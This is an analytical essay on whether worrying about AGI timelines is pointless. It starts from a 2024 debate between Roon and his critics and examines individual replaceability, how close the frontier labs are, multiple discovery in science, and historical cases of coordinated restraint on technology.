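# Are AGI timelines worth worrying about? Inevitability, individual control and responsibility

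## What is the argument that worrying about AGI timelines is idle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and a forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. In late February 2024, an OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon wrote on Twitter that things were accelerating and that almost nothing needed to change course for AGI to arrive. He called worrying about timelines "idle anxiety, outside your control," and said people should be anxious about "stupid mortal things" instead, such as whether their parents hated them.

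In a follow-up, he argued from his own position that AGI would still happen if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped dead. He added that if he felt no control, everyone else certainly shouldn't feel any.

### The exchange

In early March 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, published a post recording the argument that followed. Roon's critics all thought he was wrong but disagreed about why. One, who posts as Simeon, claimed that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the forefront and that OpenAI alone was more than a year ahead, so any one of those people could move the date. He gave no source for either number. Tolga Bilge broadly accepted Roon's point that if OpenAI paused, a less responsible company would take its place and the capital would follow, but he thought this was why governments have to step in. Simeon and Bilge can't both be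 right about OpenAI, because if one researcher there can shift the date, the whole company stopping would shift it much more.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, said that AGI requires huge numbers of very highly paid engineers, an unrestricted supply chain for very complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies gamble. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, thanked Roon for his candour and said that people now had to do something about it. Mowshowitz's first reaction was similar. He thought that if nobody had control over something this important, that sounded like a reason to try to get some control.

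Roon complained that his critics had missed his point that it's better to be anxious about things one can control. He said political culture teaches people to mistake generalized anxiety for civic duty. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, saying that most people on Earth are not trying to gain any control over AGI, and should not be, and that their anxiety is useless. But he objected to extending the argument to everybody.

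Leahy then argued at length that the post reflected the psychology of clever people in San Francisco who give up their agency to be free of anxiety. Roon replied that Leahy had misunderstood him. Leahy was "obviously not powerless", nor were his students, and he should do what he could for his cause. Roon wanted to discourage people from spending their time on cosmic eventualities they have no insight into, such as AGI and gamma-ray bursts. He thought even a researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) does better to play with the questions than to let neuroticism drive the work. His rule was "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome". He had followed it himself by going to OpenAI's leadership when a deployment worried him, and each time his worry turned out to be mistaken.

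Leahy was not satisfied. He replied that he wanted the world to be good, which is different from feeling good about it, and that an ethic of duty can justify anything if people get to pick the duty. An onlooker, Christian Keil, objected that Leahy had explained why Roon's outlook would be bad if it were mistaken, but had never shown that it was mistaken. Leahy agreed. In Keil's summary, Roon thinks that the main forces shaping the world operate above the level of individual intention, while Leahy thinks that the world is a machine people can deliberately alter. Mowshowitz commented that both views are obviously true. They are compatible, so the disagreement must be about a more specific claim, and we have to write out Roon's argument to find it.

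### The argument, step by step

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, so that it would still happen if any one of them were removed. The counterfactual difference a person makes is the gap between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not. No single cause of an overdetermined outcome makes a counterfactual difference. Joint control is the power of a group to change an outcome that no member can change alone.

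Roon's two posts then come to something like this:

1. Present trends are enough to produce AGI.
2. No single person's withdrawal would change that.
3. So nobody controls the arrival of AGI.
4. Worry about what one cannot control is idle.
5. So worry about AGI timelines is idle.

Step 1 is a forecast, and Roon flagged it as his opinion. People with similar inside knowledge have doubted parts of it. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he later concluded that models would also need to learn continuously from experience and to perceive through several senses. He still expects AGI by 2029, so he doubts the method more than the outcome. Step 1 can still hold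 if the "present trends" include the discovery of new methods. But then the trend consists partly of particular researchers having ideas, and the argument depends more on step 2.

PauseAI's reply shows another limit of the argument. Current trends are enough to produce AGI only if they continue, and they continue only while people supply the money, chips and permission. So even if AGI requires no change in these trends, it doesn't follow that people can't change them.

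Whether step 2 is true depends on how readily others would make up for lost people or companies, and the next section covers the evidence on that. The wording also matters. One reader of Mowshowitz's post stressed that Roon had said "half" his colleagues. If all of OpenAI vanished, the claim would rest on rivals building AGI. If half of it vanished, the claim might only be that the company was already so close that the remaining staff would build it. A long lead over competitors would undermine only the first version, and a decision to close OpenAI would defeat only the second.

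The thought experiment also has Roon dropping dead, which is an odd test of a person's influence, because a living researcher who stops working can explain why, persuade colleagues, talk to legislators or organise a walkout. So even if her labour is perfectly replaceable, she may still make a difference.

The argument breaks down at step 3. From "no one alone can change this" Roon moves to "no one can change this", and the inference is invalid. Write $C(G)$ for "the group $G$ could change the outcome". Step 2 gives, at most,

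$$\text{for every person } i,\ \text{not } C(\{i\}),$$

whereas step 3 needs

$$\text{for every group } G,\ \text{not } C(G).$$

If four porters carry a piano that three could manage, any one of them can let go and the piano stays up, but if two let go, it falls. None of the four is pivotal, meaning that the outcome does not depend on any one porter's choice given what the others do, but together they control whether the piano falls. Roon's remark that outsiders should feel even less control than he does overlooks this joint control. It compares only individuals and leaves out what a company, a profession or a government could do. It also treats how much control people feel as a measure of how much they have, though each porter might well feel that it makes no difference whether he holds on.

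Roon could repair the step by adding the premise that the groups that could change the outcome will never manage to act together. This is a serious claim, usually modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. It is also an empirical claim, open to evidence such as the calls to slow down that came from inside the laboratories in 2026, and Roon doesn't argue for it in either post.

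Geoffrey Irving rejects the model itself. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post by Mowshowitz, quotes him as arguing that the situation is now dangerous enough that nobody at a leading laboratory should do research to make models more capable, and that when one person or laboratory stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. If he is right about the second part, an individual's counterfactual difference includes her effect on other people's willingness to act, and step 2 is also doubtful. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but said he was much less confident in that position than he had been two weeks earlier.

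Roon's critics tend to overlook a limit of joint control. Even if some group could change the outcome, that doesn't give any particular person a way to influence it. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't help someone who belongs to none of the relevant groups and has no way of influencing them.

Whether step 4 is true depends on what "worry" covers. If it means repeated anxious thought about a bad outcome, the premise is plausible. If it also covers judging the outcome serious, or planning for it, the premise is false, because people who cannot stop a hurricane can still board up their windows. The premise also assumes that people already know what they can control and that this cannot change. Leahy and Mowshowitz both answered Roon by proposing to expand what people can control. People who stop paying attention because they think they are powerless will not find out where they were mistaken,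 and will not build the organisations that would give them power, so general acceptance of step 3 could help make it true.

### Whether, when, by whom and how safely

"Control over AGI" conflates at least four things: whether anyone ever builds it, when, who builds it, and how safely. A person could have some control over one of these and none over the others.

Roon's argument has a second flaw. His evidence that "AGI would still happen" doesn't support his conclusion about when it will happen. Suddenly losing half of OpenAI might delay AGI by a year without making it any less certain. Simeon's reply rightly addresses timing, although its numbers are unsupported. He said only that individuals could affect the date, not that they could prevent AGI.

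Roon himself seems to think that individuals affect who gets AGI first. Returning to the argument on 7 March 2024, he defended his idea of duty with the example of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He wrote that an Oppenheimer paralysed by indecision would have ceded the bomb to the Germans. Mowshowitz doubted this, since the Germans never got close and the Russians would have built a bomb eventually regardless. Even if the history is wrong, the example assumes that one man's resolve can decide who gets a world-changing technology first. Someone who believes that about Oppenheimer can't comfortably say that nobody at OpenAI makes a difference, unless he means only that they make no difference to whether AGI arrives.

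A long interview with Roon from late 2024, *roon's Heroic Duty* on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, supports this reading. On his account, people can affect who builds AGI and how safely, but cannot stop it. He thought a global pause was neither wise nor possible. Even if the pause campaigners had total influence over every company in the Bay Area, he said, "it's too late", and no international law was strong enough unless some massively bad event changed what people would accept. Yet he thought it fairly easy to "shave some percents off" the disaster scenarios through an agreed monitoring framework. He credited the laboratory teams that test models for dangerous abilities with reducing many kinds of risk, and suggested that countries might agree in advance not to build certain weapons with AI. He also wanted "the good guys" to build strong AI first, so that their systems could patch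 security holes before terrorists exploited them. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said he distrusts any analysis that starts by sorting people into good and bad guys.

The four are not independent. Delay is worth having mainly because the extra time might make AGI safer, but someone who withdraws to cause it may hand the lead to someone more careless. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader who thought Roon was basically right argued that if OpenAI gave up its lead, somebody else, quite likely somebody worse, would win several months or even a few years later. He allowed that this delay might be the difference between a good future and a bad one, but he wouldn't bet on it.

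### Inevitable eventually, or inevitable by a date

Mowshowitz used the word "inevitable" to describe the posts by Roon that started the quarrel, and PauseAI used it to contradict them. Roon did not use the word in those posts, but it has remained part of the debate. It has two senses that are easy to confuse. In *On Inevitability*, an essay of 31 August, Borretti (2026) objects that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. It is a fallacy to conclude that because something will come eventually, one may as well have it now. Few people, for example, treat the fact that they will die someday as a reason to die today.

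Borretti's remedy is to call an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. Someone might claim, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable. Borretti's essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and much of it argues that superintelligence would leave people powerless. The distinction doesn't depend on that argument and applies equally to AGI.

It also makes the idea of counterfactual difference more exact. For any number of years $n$, let

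$$D(n) = P(\text{AGI within } n \text{ years if she carries on}) - P(\text{AGI within } n \text{ years if she withdraws}).$$

In a hypothetical forecast, AGI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within four years, 50 per cent within five, and 98 per cent within both forty-nine and fifty. If one company's withdrawal would delay every possible arrival date by exactly a year, it would reduce the chance of AGI within five years from 50 per cent to 40, so $D(5)$ is ten percentage points. The chance within fifty years would stay at 98 per cent, so $D(50)$ is zero. Someone looking only at the fifty-year figure would conclude that the company has no influence, but it has quite a lot for someone whose safety research needs another year.

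Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable in the near term. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, with the same few researchers moving between employers. He asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. Two is a low count, given that Tworek describes Google as having caught up with OpenAI. Still, a government could plausibly restrain such a small, concentrated industry, which counts against step 3. But Borretti also observes that the companies arrived at the same methods in the same years. If so, losing any one researcher or company should cause little delay, which supports step 2. His evidence fits a possibility that Roon's argument overlooks, which is that individuals are replaceable but a larger group could stop the industry.

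A dated claim must give a probability before anyone can assess it, since a timeline is most useful as a spread of probabilities over many years. In *AI #194*, written in November 2026 when many forecasters had just shortened their timelines, Mowshowitz warned against treating such predictions as assurances. He advised being ready both for the world to go crazy in 2027 and for a mostly normal 2029. Events will come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time.

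An AGI timeline also needs a definition of AGI. In the 2024 interview, Roon's questioner, Liron Shapira, proposed a single AI agent that could outcompete most humans at most economic activities. Roon disliked this definition because it includes physical work, where robots lagged, although he expected something very close to general-purpose robots within two or three years. He then said that one could "very plausibly argue" that existing models were already generally intelligent. Depending on the definition, then, Roon's AGI was either a few years away or already here, and if it was already here, there was no arrival date left to worry about.

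### The weak reading and the strong one

Mowshowitz found a good message in what Roon wrote, "do not waste time worrying too much over things you do not impact", and a bad one, "no one can impact this".

On the weak reading, most people should not fret about when AGI will arrive. Nearly everyone in the exchange accepts some form of this. Roon agrees, as does Mowshowitz, who wants people to feel only as much anxiety as they need to find and carry out the most useful actions. Even Leahy conceded that for many people fretting and spiralling are worse than doing nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post went further, suggesting that people use this kind of anxiety to signal their own importance and then call it civic duty.

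On the strong reading, the argument is that nobody can affect the outcome. Roon said this in his first posts, if one takes them literally, and critics attacked this claim. He gave it up almost at once, by telling Leahy that he was not powerless, but kept the narrower position that AGI is coming and no one is going to stop it.

Roon's calm also comes from thinking the risk is low, which is separate from his argument about control. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he reluctantly put the chance that AI destroys all human value at probably less than one per cent. Anyone who believes that has less to worry about, whoever is in control. Accepting the five steps of his argument would not make a reader who puts the risk at 40 per cent as calm as he is.

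His view has also shifted since. In the same interview he said that he did not fully endorse what he wrote in the thread with Leahy, and he recast his talk of duty as a point about work. He argued that researchers cannot know in advance whether a project will succeed, and that if they spend their time worrying about whether it will, they may never give it their full skill. By August 2026 he was saying, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that the planet gets only one machine-intelligence singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) and that living through it "bodes poorly in some ways".

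The clearest evidence of a shift is a letter that employees of the leading laboratories published in July 2026, asking for government support. They wanted an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). Roon signed it as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Signing doesn't commit him to the view that AGI can be prevented, or that he could change its timing by himself. But it would be strange to sign if he still believed that nobody could control when AGI arrives.

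## Would others build AGI if any one person or company stopped?

Roon said that AGI would still happen if he and half his colleagues dropped dead. This is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would make up the work of a person or company that stopped. It can't be tested directly, because we can't observe the 2020s without OpenAI. But historians and economists have asked the same question about earlier science, and there are now some figures on how closely AI companies follow one another.

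### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) writes that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently between 1420 and 1901. They found 148, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Five men had a claim to the steamboat. At least six claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

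The sociologist Robert Merton explained the pattern in a 1963 paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem, whether because society needs the answer or because earlier research led them to it. AI seems to meet both conditions. Many companies can buy the chips and read the published methods, and thousands of researchers work on the problem.

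However, a list of repeated discoveries doesn't show how common repetition is. Ogburn and Thomas collected only ideas that several people had at once. They left out discoveries that only one person made, and those that nobody made although the tools were available. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled discovery as a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. Price found that this fitted the recorded numbers of double, triple and quadruple discoveries fairly well. But in his model, 58 per cent of the apples that get picked are chosen by only one person, and would have stayed on the tree without that person. So there could be a long list of multiple discoveries even if most discoveries depended on one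 person.

More generally, if the number of independent teams that would reach a discovery in some period follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{nobody reaches it}) = e^{-\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, as in Price's orchard, this is 37 per cent. With $\mu = 5$ it is 0.7 per cent, and removing one team's worth of effort raises it only to 1.8 per cent. How replaceable a team is therefore depends mostly on how many others are pursuing the same goal. Several are pursuing AGI, which supports Roon's view. But the formula holds only if the teams succeed or fail independently, and AI companies use similar methods and the same few chip suppliers, so whatever stops one might well stop the rest.

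The lists also depend on how loosely one describes an invention. "The steamboat", for example, covers five different boats. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on Kelly's website, mentions a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, though most of those bulbs would have been poor reading lights. Kelly concedes there that inevitability is hard to prove, because a convincing proof would need history to run more than once and come out the same way. AGI is also a loose description, which makes it more likely that somebody will build something that fits, but that doesn't mean everyone would build an equally safe version.

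Multiple discovery also doesn't determine when an invention arrives. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, on how often famous inventors narrowly beat their rivals. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, so without Bell the telephone would have arrived hardly any later. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both invented the jet engine in the 1930s, but an aircraft with Ohain's engine flew in August 1939 and one with Whittle's in May 1941. Somebody would have built a jet without Ohain, but the first flight might have come 21 months later, during the Second World War.

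Merton still thought great scientists were important. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he noted that other scientists had independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it had taken about thirty of them to match those 32. On this view, others can replace each of a great scientist's contributions, but it takes many people to replace them all.

### What happens when scientists disappear

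Better evidence would come from cases where someone was actually removed. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two-fifths died suddenly. The economists used an algorithm that compares articles by topic, ignoring citations and collaborations, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields around the papers these scientists had written in their last five years. They matched these with 31,142 subfields around similarly eminent scientists who had not died, and compared how the number of papers changed after the death.

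After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the star's subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and after five years their extra papers fully offset the co-authors' decline. This decline had little effect on the field partly because the co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of its papers. Losing a fifth of their output removes a little over 2 per cent of the total, while the 8.6 per cent increase from everyone else adds over 7 per cent. For all authors together, Azoulay and colleagues measured a rise of 5.2 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

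When a leading scientist dies, her research group loses the ideas, grants and contacts it relied on. Most of the field never relied on her, and some outsiders had apparently stayed away because of her. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing within the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep rivals out, and concluded that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter people. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could control funding or publication.

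This isn't enough for me to conclude that AI researchers are replaceable. The counts leave out the star's own papers, before and after the death, so newcomers made up for what the co-authors stopped writing, but not necessarily for what the star would have written. Paper counts also don't show whether a particular breakthrough was delayed. And Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than yeast genetics in this respect, because an outsider with a good idea about training large models needs somebody's data centre, not just the kind of grant a yeast geneticist could apply for.

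In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger removal of researchers. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities in 1933, and within two years the universities had lost more than a tenth of their physicists and chemists and nearly a fifth of their mathematicians. Waldinger followed researchers in these three fields from 1925 to 1938 and compared those whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had not. He found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive, even when the colleagues they lost were very good.

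The departments declined even though individual colleagues carried on much as before. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a mathematics faculty made its doctoral students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become full professors. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he estimated that losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations. The damage lasted for decades, whereas departments recovered from wartime bombing of their buildings. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they attract other good scientists.

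Many of the dismissed scientists kept working elsewhere. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigré chemists' fields. Similarly, people who leave an AI company usually stay in the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later Anthropic released the model that ended OpenAI's longest lead. A researcher who quits to join a rival changes which company gets her work, but may not slow the field at all.

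### How close the AI companies are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to figures it published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for a hundred days.

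The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That makes the race sound closer than it was, because Epoch counts models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 for another 98, so the company was in front for over six months. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a new leader, even one well within the margin of error, which makes some leads look shorter than they were.

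The gap between a company's best model and its best rival's is a more useful measure of replaceability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161.0 on the index, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty on each score spans about eleven points. If OpenAI had closed that week and withdrawn its models, the best remaining model would have been about as good. However, the index covers only released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released.

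Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, roughly indicate how quickly the leaders' abilities spread. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also depends on the skill. Barry put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the newest figures, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

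### Simeon's two claims

These figures partly test Simeon's claim to Roon in 2024 that OpenAI alone had a lead of more than a year. For released models he was nearly right, since GPT-4 led for thirteen days less than a year, but that lead ended in almost the same week that he made the claim. OpenAI may have been further ahead internally. No model has since led for even a third as long, so anyone repeating the claim today would need evidence that OpenAI has large unreleased advances.

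He also claimed that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the forefront, and that any one of them could affect timelines. Nobody has measured this directly. But Anthropic caught up to OpenAI with different people, and Chinese companies followed within months, which shouldn't have been possible if OpenAI had depended on a few people whose skills existed nowhere else. At most, the claim could be true of the group as a whole. The field might slow badly if a couple of hundred people across all the leading companies left together, even though it could manage without any one of them.

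Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows that a method works before spending money on it, can read whatever the leader publishes, and can train on the leader's outputs. So how quickly others matched GPT-4 doesn't prove they would have built a similar model at the same time if nobody had shown them it was possible.

### Why companies pay so much for one researcher

Companies presumably wouldn't offer AI researchers so much money if they thought researchers were easy to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg then met him, and Meta roughly doubled the offer.

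They can believe this without believing that the hire will bring AGI much closer. Football clubs pay enormous fees for strikers, and without any particular striker the league would still play the same number of matches. What the club buys is a better position in the table. Suppose that coming first is worth $50 billion more to an AI company than coming second. A researcher who raises its chance of coming first by half a percentage point is then worth

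$$0.005 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$250\text{ million}.$$

If a company's closest rival would have built AGI seven weeks later, winning the race brings the date forward by at most seven weeks. The value of winning to the company depends on the size of the prize rather than on this gap. A closer race can therefore push salaries up while making each company matter less to the date. Hiring someone also takes her away from a competitor, which is worth paying for even if the field gains nothing.

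Meta's results fit this explanation. Llama 4 Scout, which it released in April 2025, scores 130.5 in the Epoch AI data, more than 16 points below OpenAI's o3, released the same month. A year later, after the hiring spree, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6, about 3 points below the leader at the time. The comparison is imperfect because Scout was not Meta's best model and Meta was also spending heavily on chips.

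Another explanation for the high pay is more favourable to Simeon. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing saves $500 million if one researcher makes it all one per cent more efficient. That is a real technical gain, and it would speed up the whole field once the idea leaked. We'd expect high pay whether researchers mostly help their employers overtake rivals or mostly advance the whole field, so we can't tell which from pay alone. I put more weight on how quickly rivals catch up, which suggests that even the real gains soon stop depending on the person who made them.

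### Szilard and the graphite

The best historical example of one person changing when a technology arrived may be Leo Szilard, who persuaded some physicists to keep their work secret. In early 1939 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring.

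In 1940 Szilard had more luck. Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia University had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to keep a reaction going. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi thought this was absurd, but George Pegram, a senior physicist there, took Szilard's side and the team didn't publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers later put out of action. Fermi had a graphite reactor running in Chicago by December 1942, while Germany still had no working reactor when the war ended.

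Publishing the Columbia figure would have given German physicists good reason to doubt Bothe's, but it might not have changed much. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the army still decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. A bomb would also have needed a huge industrial effort, which Germany declined to make in 1942. So Szilard may have delayed a German reactor by a year or more, or not at all, and he did not delay the American bomb, which he was trying to speed up.

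Szilard also had advantages that few AI researchers share, since his field was tiny and progress depended on a single measurement. Even then, he needed Pegram's support and Fermi's reluctant consent, and his attempt the year before had failed because one group wouldn't go along with it. Still, without him Fermi would probably have measured the graphite anyway and published the result. Others could have done Szilard's laboratory work, but perhaps nobody else would have argued for secrecy so stubbornly.

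### One employee, one company, every leading company

For a single employee, step 2 of Roon's argument is probably true. If she stopped, her project may stall and her close colleagues may get less done, but other people in her company and at its rivals are working on much the same problems. AI tools may also be making ordinary labour easier to replace. In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have traded 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, and I assume people imagined giving up their least useful colleagues. The same document reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while the one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, so a few people may be becoming harder to replace while most become easier. The most likely exceptions are people with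 an important idea that nobody else has had yet, or those who, like Szilard, can change what other people do, though how far they could move the date is a separate question.

A single company could delay AGI less by stopping now than when GPT-4 came out. If OpenAI had shut down in the middle of 2023, the frontier might not have advanced for most of a year. In 2026 the delay would be more like weeks, or a few months if the company had a much better unreleased model. Its staff, customers and investors would mostly move to its rivals, as Tolga Bilge expected, which would shorten the delay further. Roon's claim about OpenAI is therefore stronger now than when he made it.

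If all the leading companies stopped at once, things would look very different. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. It is tempting to conclude that if every American company stopped, China would take over and AGI would be seven months late. That assumes the followers could keep up the leaders' pace with nobody to follow. Suppose instead that the followers are $L$ months behind, that AGI lies $T$ months ahead of the leaders at their present pace, and that the followers on their own progress at a fraction $r$ of that pace. Then

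$$\text{delay} = \frac{L + T}{r} - T.$$

With $L = 7$ and $T = 36$, the delay is seven months if $r = 1$, but fifty months if $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$. I don't know of any good estimate of $r$. The followers would lose the leaders' published methods, the outputs of new models to train on, and the assurance that the next step is possible. They might gain some of the leaders' money and staff. Roon's claim was about losing part of one company, so we can infer very little about $r$ from it.

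## Could people acting together stop or delay AGI?

Roon's argument works only if the groups that could stop AGI never do. People who expect them to fail usually point to competition. Each company or government that might hold back expects a rival to carry on, so nobody holds back.

### The case for inevitability

AGI would be worth trillions of dollars to whoever sold it. A company that paused to make its models safer would risk losing customers, investors and staff to one that didn't. Governments have a military reason to hurry too, since AI could help them fight with autonomous weapons, break into enemy networks and analyse intelligence. Nate Sharpe, who argues in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that people should refuse to build it for now, acknowledges that everyone in the race might privately think it was madness and still be afraid of slowing down alone.

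Falling costs make restraint harder to maintain. Suppose better methods and chips cut the cost of training an AI to a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $41 million in five years. Governments could probably monitor a few dozen enormous data centres, but not everyone able to spend $41 million. A limit on the size of training runs would have to tighten every year to keep the same ability out of reach.

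The political scientist Allan Dafoe has explained how such pressures can make technology develop as if no one were directing it. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, because people obviously choose what to build. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe replied that economic and military competition filters those choices. Societies that refuse a useful machine or weapon tend to lose markets and wars to those that adopt it, so eventually mostly adopters remain. He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It can operate even when everyone chooses freely and no one wants the outcome.

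Dafoe's argument is much better than the one Sam Altman gave *The New York Times* in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." In a *Guardian* article excerpted in his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes Altman's remark and answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices. That is a good reply to Altman, but Dafoe's account already allows for choices. Answering Dafoe requires showing that the competition is weaker than it looks, or that the competitors can agree to limit it.

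Sharpe's cautionary example is Tokugawa Japan, which tried to halt technological change on its own and fell behind. It had to open its ports after American warships arrived in 1853, but by then the policy had lasted more than two centuries, partly because no stronger power had tried very hard to end it. So a country can hold back technology for a long time before competition forces it to change. Dafoe, too, thought determinism was more convincing on a large scale than for particular decisions. His mechanism is therefore good support for the claim that somebody will build AGI eventually, but rather weak support for the claim that it will happen by 2030.

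### How few would have to agree

Borretti notes that a couple of companies in one city lead the field, and a small group can reach agreement more easily. Borretti also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race. The chip supply is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The American government already uses this bottleneck to slow China down, and governments could use it to slow everyone.

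Borretti also denies that AGI's economic value makes it unstoppable. He points out that rich countries regularly give up valuable things out of caution, such as nuclear power and new housing. He overstates this when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since France gets most of its electricity from it and China is building reactors quickly. His examples also leave out military rivalry, since a country that blocks new housing faces higher rents but not a greater risk of invasion.

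He is too optimistic about politics as well. He says the AI companies have little power to oppose regulation, but Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Governments have fewer companies to regulate because the industry is concentrated, but each can afford a lot of lobbyists.

### Three cases of restraint

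Sharpe lists several dangerous technologies that people chose to restrict, but concedes that none closely matches AGI. Three of his cases are useful because their outcomes differed so much.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They agreed to this less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so intense hostility doesn't rule out an agreement. But they left out underground tests, because they couldn't agree how many inspections they would need to tell a test from an earthquake. The two superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. A limit on large AI training runs could have a similar result. Inspectors could find a giant data centre by its buildings and electricity supply, but they would have far more trouble finding a small team working on more efficient methods, and the limit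 would push researchers into that work.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme called Biopreparat. Sharpe adds that the ban was relatively easy to accept, since biological weapons made nobody money and armies had more effective weapons. AGI would be hard to inspect for and extremely profitable, so an unverified promise not to build it would probably work less well than the convention did.

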